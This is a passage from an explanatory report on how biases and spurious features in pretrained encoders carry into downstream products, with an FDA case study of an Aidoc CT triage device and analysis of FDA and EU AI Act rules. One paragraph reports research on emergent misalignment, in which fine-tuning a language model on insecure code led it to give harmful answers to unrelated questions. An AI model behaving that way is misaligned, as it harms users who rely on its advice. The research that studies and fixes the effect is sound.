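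Naturally occurring features gave similar results. The researchers pretrained a network to tell old faces from young ones on photographs that overrepresented old men and young women. After they retrained the last layer on data balanced by sex and age, the network was still more likely to classify men as old. They also adapted ordinary ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10, a small collection of labelled images. Pasting a chain-link pattern or a yellow circle onto the test images skewed the predictions of these networks but not those of networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Balancing the training set therefore doesn't always remove the bias when the encoder is frozen, which makes finding the problem early in an audit more useful than the simple model implies. The main experiments used ResNet-18, a small network by current standards.

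### What survives full fine-tuning

Newer work has not settled how much full fine-tuning reduces a bias learned in pretraining. In tests with BEE's generated pictures and with Spurious ImageNet, some sensitivity usually remained after fine-tuning, but it could increase or decrease.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, tracked one attention head in a vision transformer rather than the model's overall accuracy. Attention heads determine which parts of the image each layer draws on. In a network pretrained on everyday photographs, one of the 144 heads concentrated on the top-left corner, where hospitals often print text, in 123 of 200 COVID-19 X-rays. After the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on X-rays, the head still did so in 121 of those 123.

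It is less clear whether this affects the diagnosis. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off that attention head in a classifier for chest conditions, predictions changed for 4.9% of the affected X-rays and 5.2% of the others. With three attention heads off, the figures were 9.8% and 11.7%. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information and that tests of the output therefore cannot reveal the shortcut. But the results fit equally well with a classifier that hardly uses the text. Erasing the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes could help decide between these explanations, but their erasing experiment measured attention instead. The study is therefore good evidence that an encoded feature can survive fine-tuning, but it provides no evidence that the classifier uses it.

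### Retraining only the last layer

In the two-number model, the customer can repair the worst product without changing the encoder. Retraining the head on data with r = 0 brings its weight on h₂ to zero and every group's accuracy to 84%. This works only if the embedding still contains the core feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested whether it does in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*.

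Their main test was Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds. In training, 95% of the birds have the expected background (r = 0.9), and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. A network trained on these images was 74.9% accurate on the worst of the four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. The researchers froze everything except the last layer and trained a new one on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 92.9%, while average accuracy, weighted as in the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The two-number model has the same trade-off, because a model that stops using a usually reliable clue loses accuracy on the cases where the clue is right.

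Kirichenko and colleagues found that a Waterbirds network trained only on images where bird and background matched had still learned to recognise the birds. It classified only 38.4% of its worst group correctly with the backgrounds in place, but 94% when the birds were on plain grey. They conclude that the errors come from the weights of the last layer, not from the features beneath it. Their Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many birds, so the networks started with unusually useful features. The researchers also found the core feature in networks without pretraining, except when it was much harder to learn than the spurious one and the two always coincided in training.

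The repair worked less well for text. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 65.9% to 74.7% for sentence pairs and from 55.6% to 70.1% for toxic comments. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data and reported that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. An embedding that mixes the two properties or represents the disease too weakly would produce this result.

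The method also needs cases in which somebody has labelled the spurious feature, including enough conflict cases to balance the set. For the pneumothorax detector, a radiologist would have to find untreated patients and mark the drains. A customer can at least use an encoder audit to learn which features are worth labelling.

### Do scores on a language model predict what its products do?

Language model researchers have tested more directly than medical imaging researchers whether audit results carry over to downstream systems. They have scored many pretrained models for bias, then scored the systems built on them. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2021) used the Word Embedding Association Test, which measures, for example, whether words for careers lie closer to men's names than to women's. They compared the results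 with performance gaps in downstream systems for several tasks and languages. They found positive correlations only in very restricted settings, and in many cases the correlation was absent or negative. They recommended measuring bias in the application.

Part of the failure arose because the upstream scores and downstream tests used different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with upstream scores built from the same words as the downstream tests. The correlation was then moderate to high for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but still weak or absent for detecting hate speech. Even when embeddings had an association score of zero, accuracy on the pronoun task differed between groups by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

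*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined an upstream measure that had correlated strongly with downstream bias when researchers computed both on the same dataset. The measure explained only 2.5% of the variation in downstream bias when they computed it on a different dataset. An auditor who doesn't know the task can't choose words or sentences that match its data, and should therefore expect the weaker result.

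A correlation also doesn't show what would happen if the supplier changed the pretrained model. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from online biographies and to detect toxic comments. Before fine-tuning, they added noise to the model's word embeddings, removed gender associations from those embeddings, or replaced the pretrained weights with random ones.

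The downstream bias hardly changed, and even after the strongest removal of gender associations, the gaps across occupations had a 0.96 correlation with the original gaps. At every level of removal, surgeons whose biographies used "he" were 1.3 times as likely to get the right label as those whose biographies used "she". In a regression, a 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's to men's detection rates. Reducing the upstream bias by as much as the removal did for nurses was associated with a 0.5% change in that ratio.

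In the two-number model, the supplier lowered b with no effect on the fine-tuned model, probably because fine-tuning raised b again. A network with no pretraining ended up with almost the same gaps between occupations (a correlation of 0.93), so the biographies alone were enough to produce them. What matters for a fine-tuned product is b after fine-tuning, which an auditor of the original model doesn't see.

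The toxicity task shows the reverse. When Steed and colleagues deleted every mention of identity terms such as "gay" from the training comments, a network without pretraining lost its bias against them, but the pretrained RoBERTa largely kept it. RoBERTa had presumably learned from the web that the word often appears in abuse. Like the yellow square, the association reached the product even though the customer's data didn't contain it. They also found that equalising the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation changed little, because the rest of the text still differed, so counting pronouns was a poor way to measure or reduce r.

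### Language models used through prompts

These experiments all retrained a model or built a new classifier on it. Many products now adapt a large language model with a prompt, without changing its weights, which removes one reason the downstream model might differ from the one the auditor examined.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, argue that the older negative results don't apply to this case. They gave four models sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun. For each occupation, they compared how often the model linked it to "he" and to "she", first by letting the model complete the sentence and then by asking a multiple-choice question. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or higher for every model. Adding worked examples to the prompt had little effect on the correlations. In tests of other stereotypes, the correlations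 were at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

The high correlation means that the same occupations had the most bias before and after prompting, but the amount of bias could still change. For Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a simple question. The table also gives identical figures on all eight measures for Llama 3 8B and Mistral with simple questions, so one of those rows is probably a mistake. Both measurements used the same sentences and formula, the condition that *Choose Your Lenses* found to matter. The result is encouraging for an auditor who can guess the task well enough to write similar test sentences.

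An audit predicts a model's behavior on a task much less well when the test looks less like the task. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight language models to divide 100 points among possible social backgrounds for people with Chilean surnames. Seven of the eight gave significantly more points to high-status backgrounds when the surname was common among the elite than when it was ordinary, and Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 62 more. The models then scored 192 invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid, with only the name changing. For five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, the effect of an elite surname was within 0.1 standard deviations of zero. Only Llama 4 Maverick showed a nominally significant effect, of just 0.095 standard deviations, and it had one of the weakest associations between surname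 and status.

The correlation between association and decision across the eight models was 0.20. Abdullah X calls this estimate imprecise, and with so few models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The finding that effects on decisions were small is firmer. Each candidate's file contained clear evidence to judge by, which may explain why the results differ from those of the pronoun study. In that study, too, Llama 3 70B was far less biased when the sentence made the answer clear (5.6% before prompting) than when it was ambiguous (38.4%). An audit of associations is probably more informative about products that must answer with little evidence.

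Researchers reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a large language model to write insecure code made it give harmful or unethical answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains this as a shortcut in which the pretrained model already represents some general factor that goes along with insecure code, and fine-tuning makes the model rely on it more. If that is right, auditors could find the factor in the original model but would have had no obvious reason to object to it, because a model presumably has to represent it to recognise harmful advice.

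### Repairing the encoder or the product

The main argument for repairing the encoder is that otherwise the work falls to whoever adapts it to each task. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, point out that a repair made for one task may not carry over to the next, so each new task can require more data, new labels for sensitive attributes and another choice of fairness measure. They propose reducing bias in the upstream model before fine-tuning it. Kauffmann and colleagues, who repaired CLIP for the same reason, add that retraining a released foundation model is expensive, so a known flaw may persist for a long time unless the supplier fixes it while building the model.

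The two-number model partly supports them. For a customer with r = 0.8 who doesn't know about the problem, lowering b from 3 to 0.3 raises the conflict group's accuracy from 27% to 82%. A small company without labels for the spurious feature could not get this improvement by retraining its classifier head.

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence for upstream repair than Steed and colleagues did. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, they asked three open language models questions such as who often has difficulty paying back a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. They trained each model to make the two answers about equally probable, with a penalty for changing its responses to neutral prompts. They then used the models to build classifiers for three datasets about credit, employment and income. The classifiers were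 fairer between men and women in most settings, with no significant loss of accuracy.

This repair worked when removing gender associations from RoBERTa did not, but the models, tasks and methods all differ, so no single explanation is certain. One plausible reason is that the training questions, like the products, were about money and work. The researchers had a fair idea of the task before they repaired the model, and a supplier of a general encoder may not. Adding downstream repairs improved fairness further, so the upstream repair was incomplete.

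Wang and Russakovsky (2023) give the main reply in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They agree that fine-tuned image models can inherit biases from pretraining, but found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct them, often with a negligible loss of performance. This is consistent with Salman and colleagues' result for full fine-tuning. The finding is less useful to customers who keep the encoder frozen or who, like the developers of the toxicity classifier, can't easily tell which changes to the data would work.

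The other objection, which also applied to removing CLIP's text detectors, is that some customers may need the feature. In the two-number model, a product that estimates a patient's age has to predict s itself, and lowering b from 3 to 0.3 cuts its accuracy from 99.9% to 62%. Two recent methods for language models avoid this problem by intervening during fine-tuning. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) treats correlations left over from pretraining as a hidden influence on the answers and tries to break their link with the new task. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* leaves the suspect factor in the model, since the task may legitimately need it, and prevents fine-tuning from making the model rely on it more. It reports that, in a 32-billion-parameter coding model, this removed all the misaligned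 answers and kept 98% of the improvement on the task.

Whether the supplier or the developer should make a repair therefore depends on the feature. Almost no customer of a pathology encoder needs to know which scanner a hospital owns, and many will use the encoder frozen, so the supplier is well placed to remove that signal for everyone. But removing age would favor the pneumonia product at the expense of the osteoporosis product. The supplier can do more good by publishing how strongly the encoder records age, so that the pneumonia developer knows to check how age correlates with diagnosis in its archive.

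## How United States approval treats products built on foundation models

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a particular medical device for a particular intended use, but it makes no such decision about encoders. The agency will learn of a flaw in a shared model only if the flaw affects a product's evidence or somebody volunteers the information.

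### Finished devices and intended uses

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for an advisory committee, explains that developers generally don't intend current foundation models to be used as devices, and that other companies usually adapt them into products. A supplier can therefore offer an encoder that turns any X-ray into 1,024 numbers without permission, but a company needs permission to offer a product that uses those numbers to flag collapsed lungs.

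A product's intended use determines what the company selling it has to prove. A pneumothorax detector has to work well on patients without a chest drain if the company intends it for triage, but not necessarily if it is only for monitoring treated patients.

A device can reach the market by three main routes. In a 510(k) submission, a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The FDA then "clears" the device. De Novo review is for new types of device with low or moderate risk and no suitable predicate. A device that passes can become a predicate for later ones. Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices, whose makers must demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on a predicate.

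Comparison with a predicate can't reveal a shortcut that both devices share. If an older detector relies on chest drains, a new one that relies on them equally could get very similar results. The company's own test data therefore matters more than the comparison.

### Eleven findings from one foundation model

On January 7, 2026, the FDA cleared BriefCase-Triage: CARE Multi-triage CT Body (510(k) number K252970), an Aidoc product that checks CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis for 11 urgent findings, including appendicitis, kidney injury and blocked bowels. It alerts specialists to scans they may want to read first. It doesn't make a diagnosis, and every scan stays in the usual queue. A shortcut that makes the product miss a finding could still hurt the patient, who will wait longer if radiologists read flagged scans first.

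The predicate was another Aidoc product, which looks for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. The FDA (2025) had cleared it the previous May. In its public summary of the newer product, which the FDA (2026) released with its clearance letter, Aidoc says that both products "have modules fine tuned from a locked foundation model" and lists this among the similarities that support equivalence.

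The summary describes one performance study, with scans from six US sites. Three senior radiologists decided the correct answer for each scan. Each finding had its own test with 280 scans, about half of them positive. The tests added up to 3,080 scans, but Aidoc used only 1,769 different ones, so many scans appeared in more than one test.

The product met the goals Aidoc set in advance for every finding. AUCs ranged from 0.974 to 1.00, against a goal of 0.95. The product detected 94.0% to 99.3% of positive scans and left 95.7% to 99.3% of negative scans unflagged, against a goal of 80% for each.

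Aidoc describes the test scans by age, sex, scanner maker and slice thickness, but gives no results for any of these groups or for individual sites. The summary doesn't mention race.

### How much harm could the totals hide?

Because the product missed so few positive scans, its overall results limit how badly it could have done on any large group of them. For example, among patients whose sex Aidoc knew, men made up 74% of those with a kidney injury and 39% of those without one. A rule that called every man injured and every woman uninjured would have been right about 67% of the time. If the model used sex as a shortcut, the test's 36 women with kidney injuries would be in the conflict group. The product missed two kidney injuries in total, so it must have found at least 34 of the 36, or 94%.

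The table repeats this calculation for four findings. Aidoc also tested four other alarm thresholds for each finding, and the last column uses the one with the fewest false alarms.

| Finding | Positive scans | Less common sex among them | Missed at the default threshold | Lowest possible detection rate for that sex | Same, with fewest false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | 140 | 36 women | 2 | 94% | 83% |
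| Pelvic fracture | 143 | 48 men | 5 | 90% | 75% |
| Abdominal or pelvic abscess | 139 | 52 women | 7 | 87% | 85% |
| Kidney stone causing a blockage | 150 | 55 women | 9 | 84% | 67% |

These are worst cases, which assume that every missed scan came from the less common sex. The real detection rates may be the same for men and women, and Aidoc could show this by publishing two more numbers per finding. The detection rate for a small group, however, could be much lower than the overall rate. If five of the scans showing injured kidneys came from one unusual scanner, both missed cases could be among them, which would make the detection rate for that scanner 60%.

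Readers can't do this calculation for scanner makers, because Aidoc's summary gives the number of scans from each maker without dividing them by diagnosis. GE machines produced 101 of the 280 scans in the kidney injury test, but the summary doesn't show how many of those 101 patients were injured. The same problem arises with contrast agent, a dye that makes some tissues stand out. Doctors often scan for kidney stones without it. If most scans with stones lacked the dye and most of the others had it, a model could do well by recognising its absence. Aidoc included scans with and without the dye but doesn't give the number of each.

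The negative scans are more reassuring in one respect, because they included patients with other problems, such as inflammation, cancer and injuries. This makes it harder for a model to succeed by treating any sign of illness as evidence of the finding, as some models did in Cooke and colleagues' tests with edited X-rays. But Aidoc doesn't say how many of these patients there were.

Aidoc says the test cases were distinct "in time or center" from the training cases, so some may come from hospitals that had supplied training scans earlier. If a hospital signature, such as the look of a scanner's images, accompanied a disease in the training scans from one of these hospitals, it could still do so in the test scans.

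Aidoc also had no record of sex for a few patients in the tests for spleen, liver and kidney injuries and pelvic fractures, and all of these patients were positive. Hospitals sometimes treat badly injured people before anyone knows who they are, which could explain the missing records. But the positive scans may also have come from a source with poorer records. In that case, a model could score better by recognising the source, as the head on PubMedCLIP probably did with COVID-19 X-rays. There were at most nine such patients per finding, so this is only a reason to ask Aidoc where the positive and negative scans came from.

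In the summary, Aidoc doesn't describe the encoder itself, identify its pretraining data or report any test of its embeddings. "Locked" means the weights no longer change, but a reader can't tell whether fine-tuning altered the encoder or only the layers added to it. The FDA may know more, because it sees the full submission, which companies don't publish. The summary is also not entirely reliable, since its conclusion wrongly describes both products as detecting pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. That sentence was probably left over from a summary for a different product.

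Aidoc says on its website that the clearance "validates" its foundation-model approach. The study supports the narrower claim that this product accurately found 11 conditions in scans from six sites.

### Which products share a model?

Public records make it hard to tell which products contain a foundation model. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026), an article by a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, lists 14 devices as of May 1, 2026. Only two, both from Aidoc, have the words "foundation model" in their FDA summaries. The summaries of four others, including ArteraAI Prostate, mention transformers or self-supervised learning. ArteraAI Prostate analyses pathology slides and reached the market by the De Novo route.

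Innolitics inferred the other eight from press releases, research papers and the products' range of abilities, so the total is only a rough guide. It includes Paige Prostate, even though Innolitics says that product is older than Paige's foundation model and uses an earlier design. The list probably also misses some products, because companies often describe new designs only as "deep learning". Innolitics says Aidoc did this in its summary for the aortic dissection product. Aidoc's later summary connects the product to a foundation model.

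If researchers found a serious flaw in a widely used encoder, a hospital would want to know which of its products contained that encoder, but it could not rely on FDA summaries to find out. Innolitics reports that the FDA plans to tag devices that use foundation models. Hospitals could use the tag to trace a flaw only if it identified the model and its version.

### A past clearance does not prove competence

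In April 2026, the FDA rejected a petition from the radiology company Harrison.ai to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. One type was triage software, the category that includes Aidoc's products. The proposal was broader than the lighter review a company might hope for when the FDA has already cleared one product built on its foundation model.

Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes the agency's reply that holding a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient in" the processes used to develop even the cleared device, let alone that it will use suitable processes for future ones. The FDA pointed out that each new diagnosis can require different clinical expertise, a different data collection plan and a different way of deciding the correct answers.

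The agency also looked back at every 510(k) it had cleared over several years for one type of computer-aided detection or diagnosis software. It had put every one on hold during review, partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many came from manufacturers that already had a similar authorised product. This is good evidence that experienced companies still submit inadequate tests. It doesn't show how many of the products would have harmed patients, since a hold may require only a better analysis of the same device.

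The FDA made its argument about manufacturers, but it applies at least as well to encoders. One product's success is weak evidence that the next product built on the same encoder will succeed, because the developers may train on different archives.

Harrison.ai's petition also claimed that radiologists would readily notice software changes that affected safety. The FDA disagreed. Often nobody knows a patient's true condition when the software produces its output. On a screening mammogram, for instance, a doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether a suspicious result is correct. Shortcuts make this problem worse. When a detector misses a pneumothorax because the patient has no chest drain, its output looks the same as it would for a healthy patient.

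More than 45 people and organisations had commented on the petition, and most opposed it. The decision has wide effects, since the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) route in 2025 alone.

### Replacing the encoder after clearance

When the FDA rejected the petition, it suggested that manufacturers use predetermined change control plans to achieve some of the same aims. In such a plan, a company describes certain future changes and how it will test them as part of its submission. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. The agency authorised the first plans in 2020, several years before Congress gave it specific authority to do so, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

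Neither the clearance letter nor the summary for Aidoc's 11-finding product mentions such a plan. The letter refers Aidoc to the FDA's guidance on when a software change needs a new 510(k). Even when a change doesn't need one, the company has to review, approve and document it.

A plan could help a developer adopt a repaired encoder quickly, but its tests have to cover the conflict group. Suppose a plan allows a company to switch to a new version of an encoder whenever overall accuracy doesn't fall. In the two-number model, an encoder that represented age more strongly raised overall accuracy but made accuracy much worse for the conflict group. If age and diagnosis were linked in the test data too, such a version would pass the company's test unless the plan set a minimum accuracy for the conflict group.

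Suppliers sometimes change a model without the device maker asking. Such a change is unlikely to affect a product that contains its own copy of the encoder, but it is possible when the product sends images to a supplier's server and receives embeddings, as with the chest X-ray model in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*. The FDA is asking how manufacturers should detect and evaluate these changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the options for changes in general, which range from recording them in the manufacturer's own quality system to getting FDA authorisation before making them.

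### A confidential file about the model

The question about supplier changes comes from *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that the FDA published on August 18, 2026. The FDA stresses on the paper's web page that the paper is not guidance and proposes no change of policy. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses.

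One of its ideas is a Foundation Model Device Master File. A device master file is confidential information that a supplier gives directly to the FDA. With the supplier's permission, a device maker can cite the file, and FDA reviewers can then read it when they assess the device. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer who spoke to MedTech Dive, compared the idea with a file the FDA already uses for drugs. For example, a maker of gel capsules may want to keep its ingredients secret from the drug companies it supplies, but the FDA needs to know them.

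The law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists what a file might contain:

- the model's design and where its training data came from
- supported uses, known limitations and ways in which the model fails
- results on healthcare benchmarks and for subgroups
- safety guardrails
- commitments about updates, and whether the supplier keeps audit logs

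Filing would be voluntary and would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective for its intended users and setting. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the discussion paper's statement that the target of evaluation is the final device, "and not the foundation model standing alone".

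Such a file could let FDA reviewers combine the supplier's audit of the encoder with the device maker's knowledge of its own training data, which neither company can do alone. If the reviewers saw signs of a shortcut in the combined information, they could ask for results on the conflict group. One file could also support reviews of many products, which would save work.

However, the device maker might never see the file, because the supplier would not have to disclose the information to each device maker, according to Hall Render. A developer who doesn't know that the encoder records scanner type has little reason to check how scanners were distributed in its training data. The FDA would then have to catch the problem during review, after the developer had finished the product. A supplier could avoid this by giving customers the results of its audit while keeping the model's design and training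 data confidential.

Suppliers may also choose not to file. The discussion paper acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. Innolitics thinks disclosure could help a supplier stand out, because its customers would find FDA review easier. But this incentive is weakest for suppliers whose audits have found serious problems.

### Would the file cover ordinary encoders?

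The discussion paper is about devices that use generative AI, which the FDA's 2024 briefing describes as models that produce new content resembling their training data. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper covers a device if generative methods are "integral to the device's output or functionality". The paper doesn't seem to cover a classifier that turns an X-ray into an embedding and the embedding into a probability.

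The FDA apparently doesn't count Aidoc's cleared triage products as generative either. A spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none that used generative AI. The boundary is not entirely clear, because Innolitics says UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared in December 2025, includes a large language model. It describes the model as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol, so the FDA may not regard the model as integral.

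Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of "foundation model". The 2024 briefing uses the term for generative models that suit many tasks, whereas researchers also use it for encoders that only produce embeddings. These encoders can carry the same kinds of spurious features into many products, so there is no good technical reason to exclude them from the definition.

The idea could extend to ordinary classifiers in two ways even if the FDA keeps its narrow definition. The first is through a shared model. In an example from the 2024 briefing, one foundation model supports both a system that identifies tumour tissue and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report. If the supplier filed information for the chatbot, the maker of the tumour detector might be able to cite it too.

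The second way is more direct. The proposal relies on the FDA's existing master file programme, which Innolitics says the agency suggested in a 2024 meeting about a model intended as a component of another company's device. The supplier of a pathology or X-ray encoder could therefore probably file now. It would still have to decide what to include, and the list for generative models doesn't fit an encoder very well. For example, subgroup results require a task, so the supplier would have to train trial heads to produce them. Hall Render's list also doesn't specifically mention tests of what the embeddings encode.

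### Responses to the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, according to *GenAI*, an article by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses including device makers and suppliers of foundation models, filed *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) on the deadline, October 19.

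The Chamber objects to the paper's proposal to assess a device's "competency", an idea inspired by how doctors train and qualify. The Chamber wants the FDA to test devices on specific clinical tasks under the conditions of intended use, and to identify where a device works reliably, where it doesn't and what remains uncertain. Testing by task would suit an audit for spurious features, since a shortcut can be harmless for one task and dangerous for another. But someone would still have to ensure that a test for pneumothorax included enough patients without drains.

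The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a generative device goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Of the proposals, this one may have the greatest effect on spurious features. Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly supports it, arguing that a study before launch tests one version on one population, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics helps companies build these devices and prepare their submissions, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

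Monitoring would help only if it included conflict cases and someone established the correct answers. Tracking changes in performance would not reveal a shortcut present from the start. Another option in the paper is for independent clinicians to review a sample of outputs. If 1% of patients belong to the conflict group, a random sample of 500 would include about five, too few to estimate the group's error rate reliably. The manufacturer could instead sample more heavily from groups that an encoder audit had identified as risky. The FDA's April objection also applies to this review, because reviewers often can't tell from the image alone whether the software was right.

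It is uncertain whether the FDA will make this trade. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that in guidance on other devices the agency has suggested relying on later data, but that it has been reluctant to do so in practice. She thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers, while the proposals for testing before sale seem to fit existing procedures. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the approach as a whole would almost certainly require changes to the law.

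The head of the FDA's digital health centre has said the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington warns that this could take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance documents came years later. In the meantime, it set policy partly through decisions on individual devices, as with the first change control plans.

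## What European law requires along the supply chain

Under European law, as under American law, the finished product is assessed rather than the encoder inside it, but the EU's AI Act also places some duties on companies that supply models to others. Suppose a supplier trains an encoder on chest X-rays, a device maker uses it to build a pneumothorax detector, and a Spanish hospital buys the detector. Under the Act, the device maker is the provider of a high-risk AI system and the hospital is a deployer. The supplier's duties depend on how general the encoder is and how the supplier releases it.

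The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU's AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the Act with the changes marked, does not mention spurious features in any of the duties relevant here. The nearest term is "bias", which the Act does not define.

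### What suppliers of general-purpose models have to disclose

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for suppliers cover "general-purpose AI models", such as large language models. *Article 53* requires suppliers of these models to prepare two sets of documentation.

The first set of documentation is for the authorities, who can ask to see it. It covers the model's design, training and evaluation results, and the supplier's methods for detecting "identifiable biases, where applicable". A supplier that has used such methods has to describe them, but "where applicable" seems to exempt a supplier that never checked for biases.

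The second set of documentation is for companies that want to build on the model. Annex XII lists its minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, licence, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include methods for detecting bias, but the documentation must also give customers a "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A supplier that had found its encoder sorting images by the hospital they came from would find it hard to leave this out of an honest account of limitations, although it could still withhold trade secrets.

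Neither list requires the supplier to run a probe. A supplier that doesn't test its model has no findings to disclose, so the rule may slightly discourage testing.

Suppliers of open-source models don't have to prepare either set if they publish the weights and the model does not pose a "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model can become a supplier with its own duties, but CMS's *General-purpose AI models* reports that Commission guidance from July 2025 limits this to certain modifications.

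### When an encoder is too specialised

To count as general-purpose, a model must show "significant generality", competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and be usable in a variety of products. The definition mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data, but such training isn't enough by itself.

The chest X-ray encoder clearly meets the last condition. Whether it meets the other two is less certain, because it performs no task until somebody adds a head, and every head it supports will work from the same kind of image. A pathology encoder has a stronger case, since developers use it to recognise tumours, predict gene activity and retrieve similar cases, though all of these tasks start from tissue slides. The Act sets no minimum number of tasks, so a supplier could argue either way. The more natural reading is that both encoders fall outside the definition, while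 a model like MedGemma, which handles both images and text, would be harder to exclude.

The Act's category is therefore narrower than what researchers call a foundation model. If an encoder falls outside that category, its supplier does not have to provide either set of documentation, however many products contain the encoder. The Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which will cover some university encoders.

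### The agreement between supplier and device maker

A different rule can still apply to the supplier of a specialised encoder. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an AI model or component for it must have a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

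The Omnibus added the words "AI model", which do not appear in the earlier text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), the Brussels think tank CERRE had already interpreted "components" to include models, so the addition mostly removed doubt about whether the term covered them.

A device maker could use this rule to ask for probe results on scanner type, or for permission to run its own tests. The agreement must also reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so a pathology supplier may find it harder to refuse to share robustness scores as benchmarks like PathoROB become routine. But the article doesn't specify any tests and leaves the details to the two companies, so a start-up negotiating with a large supplier may not get much. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such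 contracts, which could include a clause about audit results.

Article 25 contains a more explicit duty to disclose "known limitations and failure modes", but it applies only when one company sells an AI system that isn't high-risk and another turns it into one that is, for instance by adapting a general chatbot to triage patients. The first company can avoid the duty by clearly stating that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An encoder that only returns embeddings may not count as an "AI system", since the Act distinguishes models from systems.

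The written agreement requirement also has an open-source exemption, which covers free tools and components "other than general-purpose AI models". The exemption probably still covers other AI models, although the Omnibus added "AI model" only to the main rule, which could be read as leaving all models out of the exemption. If the exemption didn't cover models, there would be no reason to exclude general-purpose ones from it.

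The table shows what the supplier owes a company that builds a high-risk product on its encoder.

| Type of encoder | Information under Article 53 | Written agreement under Article 25 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, not open source | Yes | Yes |
| General-purpose, open source | Only if the model poses a systemic risk | Yes |
| Specialised, not open source | No | Yes |
| Specialised, open source | No | Probably not |

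The largest gap is in the last row, which matters because developers have released many pathology encoders publicly. A device maker that downloads one can probe it because it has the weights, but it has no right to learn what the supplier already found or what the training data contained. The second row has a practical problem, because a supplier whose model anyone can download may not know which companies it should make agreements with.

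### What the device maker has to check

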